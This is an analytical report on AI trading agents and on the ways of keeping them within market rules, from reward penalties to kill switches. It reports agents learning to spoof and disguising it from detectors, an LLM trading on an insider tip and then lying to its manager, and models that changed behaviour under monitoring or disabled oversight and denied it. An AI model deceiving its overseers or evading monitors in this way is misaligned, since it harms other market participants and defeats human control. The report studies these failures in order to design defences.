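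### Instructions against the choice of model

Even specific rules in a prompt do not prevent every violation. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which attackers tried to get a trading agent to take 36 unauthorised actions. An agent without rules accepted all 36, and one with rules in its prompt accepted 20. They also review ReguSim, a simulation in which agents cited the rules and sounded compliant, but their orders did not necessarily comply.

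Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) compared the effect of instructions with the effect of the choice of model. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away and talked for five minutes with Claude, Anthropic's language model, about what they like to read. Agents built on Claude then haggled over the books on the employees' behalf. Each employee had also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it leaves much about the owner's wishes unknown. The company found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

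Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected agents' negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The significance of this result depends on which instructions the company compared. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier experiment of the same kind, one participant asked for an agent that negotiated like an exasperated cowboy. That instruction is unlikely to improve a deal much, but a firm limit on what to accept might.

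A book market resembles finance in some ways. Investors also have to explain what they want in a short conversation, and risk tolerance is no easier to describe than taste in novels. If the result carries over, two customers who give identical instructions could get quite different outcomes because their brokers use different models.

The book market differs from a financial market, however, in what participants trade. People value a novel differently, so a swap can leave both better off. A share pays every holder the same dividends, so when one agent negotiates a better price, the agent on the other side usually loses as much. The book market also had no public price to move, no borrowed money and no losses that build up over time, so it can't show whether instructions would restrain an agent that could profit from manipulation.

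Evidence from trading is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite a test, Agent Market Arena, in which the agent's design affected profit more than the choice of model did. Design includes memory and tools as well as instructions, so this doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result. Another study in their survey found that detailed prompts, written like an analyst's task list, raised Sharpe ratios at most portfolio sizes.

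An owner also cannot assume that a model will respond to instructions as a human trader would. In Federal Reserve experiments that the survey describes, language models copied other traders less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, however, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Laboratory markets of GPT agents have also produced swings that look like bubbles. Models may resist following a crowd but give too much weight to an opinion in the text they are given. No one has tested which tendency dominates in live markets.

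### Records that could reveal the goal

An owner may not be able to tell from an agent's profit alone which goal it acted on. Suppose shares rise 10% in a year, cash earns nothing and three agents each make 10%. The first put everything into an index fund. The second kept half its money in cash and chose its shares well. The third also kept half in cash, and made up the difference by trading on an insider tip.

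Analysts divide a return into the part due to market exposure, which beta measures, and the remainder, called alpha. In the example, the first agent has no alpha and the other two have an alpha of 5%. This division is useful, but the same alpha can come from skilful analysis or an illegal tip.

Even the first distinction is hard to draw with real agents. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that no run of the tested agents had a statistically significant alpha, and that a simple trend-following rule made more money than any of them. In 2022 all six models lost less than a fund tracking the S&P 500 because they held less stock, but an owner who saw only the returns might have concluded that they were skilled at avoiding losses. A year of data from a single run was not enough to tell most of the models apart, so it would be unlikely to show what each one was aiming for.

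An agent's own explanation of its trades can be useful evidence when it is incriminating, but an innocent explanation is worth much less. In one run that Onyame and colleagues print, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had acted on Sally's information and would have to deny it, then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity. Ren and colleagues cite tests on financial classification tasks in which models' accounts of which inputs mattered did not match the inputs that drove their answers. Some developers also train models on trading rewards, which shapes the written reasoning as well as the trades.

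The survey therefore proposes that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct any single decision from records. Its test has five elements, which would reveal different things about the insider trade:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | Sally's message arrived before the order |
| The agent's reasoning | The motive the agent stated, true or not |
| Link from the order to its intent | The purpose and authorisation attached to the purchase |
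| Model version and settings | Which system to rerun when checking the decision |
| Human approvals and overrides | Whether a person let the order through |

No study in the survey records more than three of the five. The survey also recommends keeping changes to the agent's memory, messages between agents, and confirmations from brokers or exchanges. With these records, a reviewer could trace both purchases in the NVIDIA example back to the false headline and see that the broker had delivered only 2,800 of the 3,000 shares the agent counted as its own.

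Even complete records show only that the agent had the tip, not that the tip caused the trade. A reviewer can test whether it did by replaying the decision with and without Sally's message. If the agent buys in 80 of 100 replays with the message and in 5 of 100 without it, the tip caused most of the buying, whatever the agent told Amy. A reviewer could test for a goal in the same way, by changing the payoffs, as Shkolnikov did, and checking whether the orders change in the direction that the stated goal requires.

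One replay is not enough, because language models often give different answers to the same question. In a study of finance tasks in the survey, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. Much smaller models almost always repeated their decisions, but were only 20% to 42% accurate. Replays also require the exact model that made the decision, which a firm may no longer have if the vendor has updated it.

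Firms may not be keeping the material they would need. US rules require broker-dealers to keep electronic records that nobody can secretly alter. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but it does not list algorithmic trading as high-risk. Ren and colleagues find that neither set of rules settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning.

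## Giving an agent goals other than profit

If a profit goal can lead an agent to spoof, collude or trade on an insider tip, its designer can try adding other goals. Tsaknaki and colleagues draw this lesson from their experiment and call for both careful reward design and regulatory safeguards. Researchers have proposed four main additions: obeying market rules, serving a client, following the owner's ethics and keeping the market stable. Nearly all the proposals keep profit in the objective, since few owners would run an agent that didn't try to make money.

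A computer can check some of these goals far more easily than others. If a client wants no more than 30% of a fund in shares, a program can compare the holdings with the limit. Spoofing is harder to detect, because the offence is placing an order with the intent to cancel it, and each order looks legal by itself. Ethical goals are also hard to check because they differ from owner to owner, as is market stability because it depends on what everyone else in the market does.

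### The price of a penalty

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

score = profit − λ × percentage of orders flagged

A detector, which is a program that looks for suspicious orders, does the flagging, and λ is now the price of a flag. Suppose an agent can choose among three strategies:

| Strategy | Profit | Orders flagged | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 5 | Score if λ = 12 |
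|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 8% | 92 | 60 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 2% | 88 | 80 | 66 |
| C | 70 | 0% | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A earns 10 more than B but has six more percentage points of flags, so A scores highest when λ is below 10/6, or about 1.67. B scores highest from there until λ reaches 10, and C scores highest above that. An owner who wants no flags at all must give up 30 of the 100 that A earns.

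An agent penalized for breaking a rule will still break it when the trade is profitable enough to outweigh the penalty, so the penalty fails on the days when breaking the rule is most profitable. With λ at 5, B normally has the higher score. But if A's profit rises to 160 on an unusual day, A scores 120 and the agent switches to it.

The agent may also find a way to avoid the flags. Suppose it learns to carry out A so that the detector notices only half of the suspicious orders. A's score becomes 100 − 4λ, which is higher than B's as long as λ is below 5. With λ at 3, the designer sees flags fall from 8% to 4% and may think the penalty is working, although the agent still places as many suspicious orders as before. Raising λ above 5 makes the agent prefer B again, but it also increases the incentive to hide, because the agent's score rises by λ for each percentage point of flags it avoids.

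*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise it as legitimate market making.

The formula counts flags rather than rule violations, so training cannot distinguish an agent that obeys more often from one that the detector catches less often. Hall wants firms to test whether an agent behaves as if it valued compliance itself or merely avoids getting caught. Switching off the detector reveals little about an agent that has finished learning, because the agent can't see the detector and will keep placing the same orders. A tester needs a second detector that works differently, or a person who reads the orders. Either would find 8% of suspicious orders under the disguised A and 2% under B.

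A tester can change what a language-model agent's prompt says about surveillance. The models that Onyame and colleagues tested made the illegal trade about twice as often when the prompt suggested that detection was unlikely, so the perceived risk of detection accounted for a good deal of their restraint.

### Learning not to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) was an early attempt to train this kind of restraint. Nobody could write a formula for spoofing, so Byrd built a detector from examples. A hand-written spoofer traded in a simulated market alongside about a thousand other agents, and Byrd cut the record into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of them from the spoofer. Byrd then trained a neural network to recognise the spoofer's sequences, given only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On sequences held back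 from training, it missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 honest ones.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent whose reward was its profit, less a small charge for every message to the exchange. It could buy immediately, bid slightly below the market, refresh that bid, cancel, sell or do nothing. It learned to spoof without any encouragement. This is better evidence that an agent can discover spoofing than an experiment with a scripted spoofer, though with only six actions to choose from, the agent had little to work out for itself.

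To discourage spoofing, Byrd multiplied the agent's profit on each successful trade by one minus the detector's score, so that a profit of $100 with a score of 0.8 counted as $20. A second version left the reward unchanged and made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score. Byrd also tested an agent that could only buy immediately, sell immediately or do nothing, and so could not spoof.

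| Agent | Detector score | Average daily profit | Average daily result of traders who read the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to spoof | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Changed choice of actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The two guided agents earned about two-thirds less than the spoofer. Byrd concludes that they remained profitable without learning to spoof, but the losses in the last column are a reason to doubt this. Traders who read the order book lost nearly 50 times as much to the guided agents as they did when the agent could not spoof. An agent that can wait for a lower price should earn more than one that must buy immediately, but that would hardly explain losses this large. The guided agents may have learned a milder kind of spoofing, or one that the detector didn't recognise.

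The reduced reward gave them little reason to stop there. By a rough calculation from the averages, the spoofer's profit would have counted as about $15,100 and the guided agent's as about $18,500, while the agent that could not spoof earned $405. In the earlier example's terms, training moved the agent from A to either B or a disguised A, and C was never competitive. Byrd acknowledges that this method inhibits only what the detector recognises, and suggests using several detectors together.

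Removing the agent's ability to spoof reduced its owner's profit by 99%. Most of the lost profit had come from misleading other traders, so it was not a loss to the market as a whole.

### Limits that a program can check

A client's limits are a better case for a hard constraint, which rules out forbidden actions however much they would earn. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji et al., 2026) compared several ways to keep an agent within an investment mandate, the written limits a client gives a fund manager. The agents divided money among ten funds that held shares, bonds or commodities. Six rules limited these holdings, and the limits depended on whether a statistical model classified the market as rising, falling or in crisis. For example, shares had to make up 40% to 80% of the portfolio in a rising market and no more than 30% in a crisis.

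One agent's reward included a penalty for breaking the rules. The researchers trained another agent with a separate term that measured how likely its portfolio was to satisfy all six rules. If the limit on shares is 30%, a portfolio with 34% in shares scores 0.16 on that rule, one with 32% scores 0.37, and one with 28% or less scores the full 1. Because the score rises as the excess shrinks, training can move the portfolio towards the limit. A penalty inside the reward gives a weaker signal because it is mixed with the day's gains and losses.

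They trained the agents on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them from January 2021 to May 2026:

| Method | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 96.2% | 116% | 0.76 |
| Profit only, told the state of the market | 97.9% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Rules built into training | 4.8% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Fixed calculation, no learning | 0% | 58% | 0.80 |

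The agent with the rules built into its training broke the mandate far less often than the others, but it earned less than half as much as either profit-only agent. Part of that difference arose because the mandate restricted shares, which did well during the test period. The researchers also set trading costs to zero, which made the profit-only agents look better because they traded much more.

Yıldız and colleagues argue that an agent can offset a penalty for breaches with extra return, whereas their method promotes compliance directly. But their method also adds a weighted term to an objective that rewards return, so the two approaches differ less than this suggests. Raising that term's weight reduced breaches from 23% of days to about 5%, but no further. They report only one weight for the ordinary penalty, and a heavier one might have done better.

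The method in the last row of the table started with equal amounts in all ten funds and moved to the nearest portfolio the rules allowed. It never broke a rule, and it beat the compliant agent on both return and Sharpe ratio, which weakens the case for training an agent to comply. When a program can calculate whether a portfolio is allowed, the agent doesn't need to learn the limits. For instance, the network can produce a number between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula can set the share of the portfolio in stocks at 40% plus 40% times that number. The share then always stays between 40% and 80%.

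Yıldız and colleagues accept that a firm would still need a separate check on a trained agent, but they see training as a way to leave that check less to correct. If an agent allocates 80% to shares and the check cuts this to 30%, the result may be a portfolio that neither the agent nor its owner would have chosen.

An agent can also satisfy every rule and still miss the client's purpose. When the researchers loosened the mandate until a single portfolio satisfied it in all market conditions, breaches fell to zero, but the agent almost stopped adjusting to them. The client had presumably set different limits for different conditions because it wanted the portfolio to change.

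*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, gives a more dangerous example. Many firms limit value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say in 5% of months. This measure does not reflect how large those rare losses are. The seller of crash insurance described earlier gains 1% in most months and loses 49% in only 2% of them, so value-at-risk at the 5% level shows no loss. The average loss over the worst 5% of months is 19%, and a limit on that figure would catch the strategy if the data include a crash.

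### Leaving things out of the reward

A designer can remove the reason for misconduct instead of adding a goal. In the earlier benchmark example, the agent had no reason to overpay once its reward left out the contract.

Hiding the contract from a reinforcement-learning agent does not stop it from overpaying if the reward still includes the contract's value. The agent would learn to overpay because high purchase prices tend to be followed by high rewards. It is safer to let the agent know about the contract but exclude the contract's value from its reward, since the agent then gains nothing from overpaying. A language-model agent, however, may infer from a prompt that mentions the contract that its owner would like a higher benchmark, and try to raise it.

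Withholding information from an agent can still help when misconduct depends on that information. Dou and colleagues' agents stopped earning collusive profits when they no longer had access to the last price. But information usually has legitimate uses as well. For example, an agent without data on its firm's holdings can't detect that buying 10,000 shares would double the firm's risk if the firm already owns 10,000.

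The owner can also restore the removed incentive by accident. Suppose a firm trains 20 versions of an agent without the contract in the reward, then keeps the version under which the firm as a whole, contracts included, made the most money. No agent was rewarded for moving the benchmark, but the firm has selected one that happened to move it in the firm's favor.

### Ethical rules that people can read

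Some owners care which companies an agent invests in. A designer can account for this by adding a sustainability score to the agent's reward, as in several portfolio agents described in the review *AI-Powered Sustainable Finance* (2026). Among the best available portfolios, raising either the return or the score means lowering the other, so the designer has to choose how much return a point of sustainability is worth. The agent will still buy shares in a company its owner dislikes if the expected return is high enough.

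In an early experiment, *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier wrote ethics as explicit rules instead. For each possible trade, their agent checks whether it can make the trade, whether its profit strategy favours it, and whether its moral rules classify it as moral, immoral or neither. The agent then applies a ranked list of principles. The highest permits trades that are profitable and moral, with nothing immoral about them. If no such trade is available, the next permits profitable trades that are merely not immoral.

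Two of these agents traded in a simulated market with eight agents that followed only the profit strategy and ten random traders for each asset. The moral rules favoured companies with certain environmental labels, such as the electrical equipment maker Legrand, and counted against producers of nuclear energy, such as EDF. The ethical agent traded Legrand most often and never traded EDF.

The EDF case also shows how hard such rules are to write. The agent's values included promoting renewable energy, which counted against a nuclear producer, and fighting climate change, which counted in its favour. The agent therefore concluded that trading EDF was both moral and immoral, and its principles gave priority to the objection, so it could not trade the stock. Since the ban covered selling as well as buying, the agent had to keep any EDF shares it had received at the start, even if its owner wanted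 a portfolio free of nuclear energy.

The owner could find the rule responsible for a decision and change it, which is hard to do with a trained network. But the rules cover only the situations their author thought of. Cointe and colleagues also could not yet say how much the ethical rules would cost a serious trading strategy, or how many such agents it would take to affect a market.

Better programming won't settle whether nuclear power is good for the environment. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish between aligning a system with its operator's goals and aligning it with society's. A rule about which companies to buy doesn't protect the people on the other side of the trade, because an agent can follow its owner's views on nuclear power perfectly and still use spoofing to get a better price for the shares.

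### Training on the rulebook

Market rules are more widely shared goals, and they are already written down. Hall suggests training agents on them, using a method that Anthropic published in 2022 for language models. The model compares its output with a written list of principles, called a constitution, and training moves it towards answers that fit those principles better. Regulators or exchanges could require the constitution to include their rulebook.

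Hall is cautiously optimistic about this and expects each firm to need its own version. The firm would have to update the training whenever the agent's behaviour departed from what the regulator intended, and keep reinforcing the rules because neural networks can lose earlier training as they learn new things. Onyame and colleagues' results offer some support, since further training on general examples of honesty reduced illegal trades but did not eliminate them.

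Knowing the rules is not enough to make an agent follow them. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models $100,000 each to trade over ten simulated days, with the market's rules written in the prompt. A program checked every order and rejected those that broke a rule or exceeded the available money or shares. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with all the rules.

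The newer models also placed forbidden orders:

| Model | Orders rejected | Sessions without any orders | Orders rejected, leaving out those sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 22.8% |

GPT-6 Astra appears to be the most compliant, but Luo and colleagues counted a session without orders as one with no rejections. In the last column, calculated from their averages, Claude Fable is ahead. An agent can reduce its rate of breaches by placing no orders, just as one of the arbitrageurs in the cryptocurrency pilot avoided its penalties by holding nothing.

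Some orders were rejected based on details the prompt had left out, such as how many shares the model had bought that day. Supplying those details made little difference. With them, the rejection rate was 7.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable. Telling the models to be aggressive had a larger effect, raising GPT-6 Astra's rate from 3.2% to 14.6%. All three models had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. Telling them to avoid detection had no consistent effect.

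These models read the rules in a prompt and had no special training on them, so the experiment doesn't show whether Hall's method would work. It does show that testers should check an agent's orders rather than what it writes about them. An agent's explanations can also mislead a model that reviews its orders. Claude Fable approved more of the orders that the program had rejected when it could also read the trader's explanation. Explicitly instructing it to check the rules reduced this error.

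### Whether anyone can verify the goal

Brunnermeier doubts that outsiders can establish what an AI agent is trying to achieve. In the Jackson Hole paper's scenario, AI agents understand people much better than people understand them. As a result, people can neither fully specify the agents' objectives in human terms nor verify them from outside, so nobody can detect that an agent has the wrong goal. Brunnermeier calls the scenario speculative and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh its risks.

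The argument is that any written objective is only a proxy, as value-at-risk is for risk, and that an agent may also learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. Suppose designers train an agent to maximise risk-adjusted return on decades of data in which interest rates mostly fell. Long-term bonds did well throughout, so the agent may learn simply to hold them, and will keep doing so when rates rise. Reading the network's millions of numbers won't reveal this, and the agent's own account of its reasons is just more output that needs checking. Audits help less than they would with a human trader, because the auditor can't interpret what the audit finds.

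The claim about specification holds well for spoofing and ethics, but not for an investment mandate, since a short program can decide whether a portfolio satisfies it. The claim about verification is too strong. To expose the agent that had learned to hold bonds, a tester could run it on simulated data with rising rates, without understanding the network's internals. Yıldız and colleagues found a similar fault just by looking at holdings. When given the state of the market, their profit-only agent raised its shareholding from 55% in rising markets to 68% in a crisis.

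Raghuram Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asks whether humans are any less misaligned or opaque than AI agents. Finance already has ways to manage people whose motives are hidden: they must put up collateral, risk their own money, and work under supervision. Rajan also points to constitutional training and research on interpreting neural networks as ways to make agents easier to align and explain. Software is easier to test than people in one respect, because a firm can run the same agent through the same situation a thousand times.

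Behavioural tests can miss rare breaches. If an agent breaks no rule in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of breaches in such situations could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a firm that places a million similar orders a day, that rate would mean 3,000 breaches a day. The tests also do not show how the agent would behave in situations that nobody tried, such as the shocks from which Hall's hypothetical Flo would profit.

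An agent might also recognise when it is being tested. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which language models changed their behaviour when they saw signs of monitoring, and in which some disabled oversight and then denied it. Researchers had deliberately set up these situations, and Brunnermeier concludes only that passing a test before deployment may give weaker assurance about behaviour afterwards. The evidence supports that conclusion but not the stronger claim that a wrong goal is undetectable, since researchers did detect the behaviour.

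Brunnermeier proposes leaving the objective deliberately incomplete. The agent treats its instructions as evidence of what people want, so it has a reason to ask when it is unsure. Suppose a trade is worth 10 if the regulator would allow it and −50 if not, and the agent estimates an 80% chance that it is allowed. Trading without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. Asking first costs 1 in delay but avoids the bad outcome, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. An agent that treated profit as its complete objective would trade without asking.

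This is appealing for rules that nobody can fully write down, but it depends on someone giving the right answer in time, and many trades can't wait for a person. A more serious problem is that the remedy is meant for a scenario in which people can't understand the agent's actions. Brunnermeier warns elsewhere in the paper that such people will approve those actions blindly. An agent that asks them for guidance won't learn much.

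### Stability as a goal

Market stability is the hardest goal to give an individual agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, warns that market makers that learn may all withdraw at once when volatility rises, and asks how reward functions could maintain liquidity as a collective good. Suppose that staying in the market during a crash costs one market maker $10,000 and saves other traders $30,000. The agent will stay only if its objective gives other traders' savings at least a third as much weight as its own profit. Its owner has no commercial reason to add that weight, and someone would have to estimate how much other traders would have lost if the agent had left.

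That estimate is very difficult because an agent sees prices but not how much it contributed to them. In Aldridge's model, herd-followers can push prices hard enough that a fall is followed by another fall 84.1% of the time. If one of 100 equally large herd-followers starts trading against the herd, the figure drops only to 83.6%. By a rough calculation, the agent would need about 45,000 periods of each behaviour to detect the difference reliably. With hourly prices, that is more than ten years, even in a market that never closes.

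The state of the market as a whole is much easier to observe. Aldridge proves that, in the same model, 27 returns are enough to tell with 95% confidence whether traders are on balance prolonging price moves or reversing them. If their combined effect is only a tenth as strong, about 2,700 returns are needed. A supervisor could measure stability from public prices, but the measurement wouldn't make a useful reward because every agent would receive nearly the same amount however it behaved.

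In *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets*, Cooper, Davis and colleagues (2020) propose that the ethical goal of automated markets is effectiveness. They argue that trading systems will evolve to promote it unless excessive regulation interferes. They believe this is largely happening already, and that society should benefit as long as effectiveness increases.

This approach is attractive because no agent has to estimate its own effect on stability, and nobody has to decide what every investor should think about nuclear power. The narrower spreads that followed the automation of market making, and Gode and Sunder's experiments with random bidders, suggest that a market can serve people well even when its participants aren't trying to. Cooper and colleagues' argument concerns systems that already meet their criteria for being prudent and ethical, so it doesn't defend every way of making a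 profit.

Much of the argument depends on that condition, and someone still has to enforce it. Competition improves a market when agents earn more by offering better prices, but simulations show that they can also earn more by spoofing or colluding. In Byrd's market, the agent that sought only profit earned about three times as much as either guided agent by inflicting far greater losses on other traders. Whether restrained agents can survive such rivals depends on which behavior competition rewards.

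## Order checks, kill switches and trading halts

Some limits apply whatever an agent's objective is. Pre-trade controls are separate software that can check an order and block it before it reaches an exchange. Unlike a penalty in the agent's reward, a block can't be offset by earning more profit. If these controls fail, a firm can use a kill switch to cancel a system's orders and stop it trading, and an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

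### One order on its way to the exchange

Suppose a fund's agent trades through a broker. It holds 92,000 shares of a company, has an order waiting to buy 4,000 more, and now tries to buy another 5,000 at up to $10.03. The last price was $10.00. The broker's software compares the new order with limits that the broker has chosen:

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band | $9.50 to $10.50 | $10.03 | Pass |
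| Order size | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares | Pass |
| Position, counting waiting orders | 100,000 shares | 101,000 shares | Block |
| Credit | $1.2 million | About $1.01 million | Pass |
| Message rate | 50 a second | 12th this second | Pass |

The order fails one check, which is enough to stop it from leaving the broker. It fails only because the position check counts the 4,000 shares the agent has ordered but not yet bought. If the agent resubmits the order for 4,000 shares, it passes.

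Most of these checks are meant to catch mistakes. A price band catches a misplaced decimal point, and a size limit catches an extra zero. The credit limit protects the broker, which may have to pay for the shares if the fund can't. The message limit stops a program stuck in a loop from flooding the exchange.

A learning agent can discover where the limits are. If the broker keeps blocking its orders for 12,000 shares, it may learn to send two orders for 6,000. Each order passes the size check, but the position check adds them together. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* says the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects firms to use such cumulative checks so that nobody can get around a limit by splitting an order. ESMA also expects firms to separate hard blocks, which nobody can override, from soft blocks, which raise an alert and wait for a person to respond.

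### What the rules require

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires these checks under the Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to every broker with direct access to an exchange. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to stop duplicate orders, orders with the wrong price or size, and orders that would exceed its credit or capital limits. The rule covers both the broker's own trading and its customers', and lets the broker set the numerical limits. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

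The EU's equivalent is the *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016, usually called RTS 6. It requires price bands, limits on the value and size of orders, message limits, and limits on market and credit risk. Firms must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the cap, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must pass their orders through its own controls, and only that firm may change the settings, so a client's agent can't raise its own limits.

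RTS 6 also requires a firm to test an agent before it trades, in an environment separate from the live market, to make sure that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, contribute to disorderly trading or stop working under stress. Someone chosen by senior management must approve the agent. The firm then limits how many assets it can trade, how many orders it can send, how many exchanges it can use and how large its positions can become. Every year the firm must reassess all its trading algorithms and check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

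These requirements suit a program that stays the same between tests. An agent that keeps learning changes a little every day, and a vendor may update a hosted language model without warning. RTS 6 requires firms to do more testing after a substantial change and to record who made and approved each material change to the software. It also makes them fully responsible for software they buy.

On 26 February, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing to help national supervisors apply the rules consistently, including to AI. According to Deloitte, ESMA warns that a series of small changes can add up to a material one. ESMA also treats trading as algorithmic if a program decides even one feature of an order, such as its timing, so a language-model agent that chooses the price is covered even if a person approves the order. Deloitte, which sells advice on complying with these rules, calls the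 briefing a turning point for firms.

In August 2025 the FCA published a review of how firms apply the UK's version of RTS 6. All the firms reviewed had pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly documented who was responsible for them, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*. Firms' simulation tests tended to focus on whether a system worked rather than on conduct risks, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. An agent that had learned to spoof efficiently could pass such a test.

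### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best-known failure of these controls was at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The failure did not involve machine learning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's loss to code it had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. The code went into Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones for different exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

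Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to check, and nobody noticed.

When trading began, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It first announced a loss of $440 million, but the total was more than $460 million.

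Other investors lost or made money from the error, depending on which side of the trade they were on. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

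#### The missing check

The trades covered 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would have helped little. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

Most of Knight's other checks screened customers' orders before they reached the router. Those orders were fine, so they passed. The error arose in the router, and the SEC found that Knight had no adequate control between the router and the market. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the problem almost at once.

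A limit on the firm's total exposure would have worked nearly as fast. The unexplained shares piled up in an account with a $2 million position limit, and if the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in about one second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. It relied instead on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

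Knight had missed all this in its own reviews. In a first assessment, begun before firms had to comply with the Market Access Rule in July 2011, its staff mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider, then or in later reviews, what would happen if the router failed. After an earlier accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed that system without reconsidering the others. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

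The missing checks would have worked equally well against a learning agent that traded too much because its simulator left out market impact, since they don't depend on why too many orders are sent.

### Kill switches

Knight needed to disconnect its router but had no procedure for when staff should do so. One of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns that stopped certain strategies when they reached a limit on profit and loss, but the router had no similar control.

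RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their waiting orders immediately, on every exchange. They must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets them stop one faulty agent without stopping everything. Software must alert staff within five seconds when signs of disorderly trading appear. The UK's version, *General Organisational Requirements*, requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor the algorithm in real time.

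A broker must also be able to cut off a client's orders, and an exchange can suspend a member firm. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires each exchange to have policies on members' kill switches, on suspending access, and on cancelling orders and trades.

A kill switch doesn't reverse trades that have already happened. If Knight had stopped its router after five minutes, it would still have had about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming a steady pace, instead of $6.65 billion. Stopping an agent can even add to its owner's risk. If an agent buys shares and is stopped before it can sell index futures to hedge them, the owner is left exposed to a fall in the market. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they would manage leftover orders and positions.

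### Halting the whole market

Exchanges also stop trading when prices move too far, whoever caused the move. During most of the US trading day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best quote stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

Market-wide circuit breakers halt all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close:

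| Fall in the index | Level, if it closed at 6,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Knight's error would probably not have set off any of these halts, because its purchases and sales were nearly equal and their effects on the index would have largely cancelled out.

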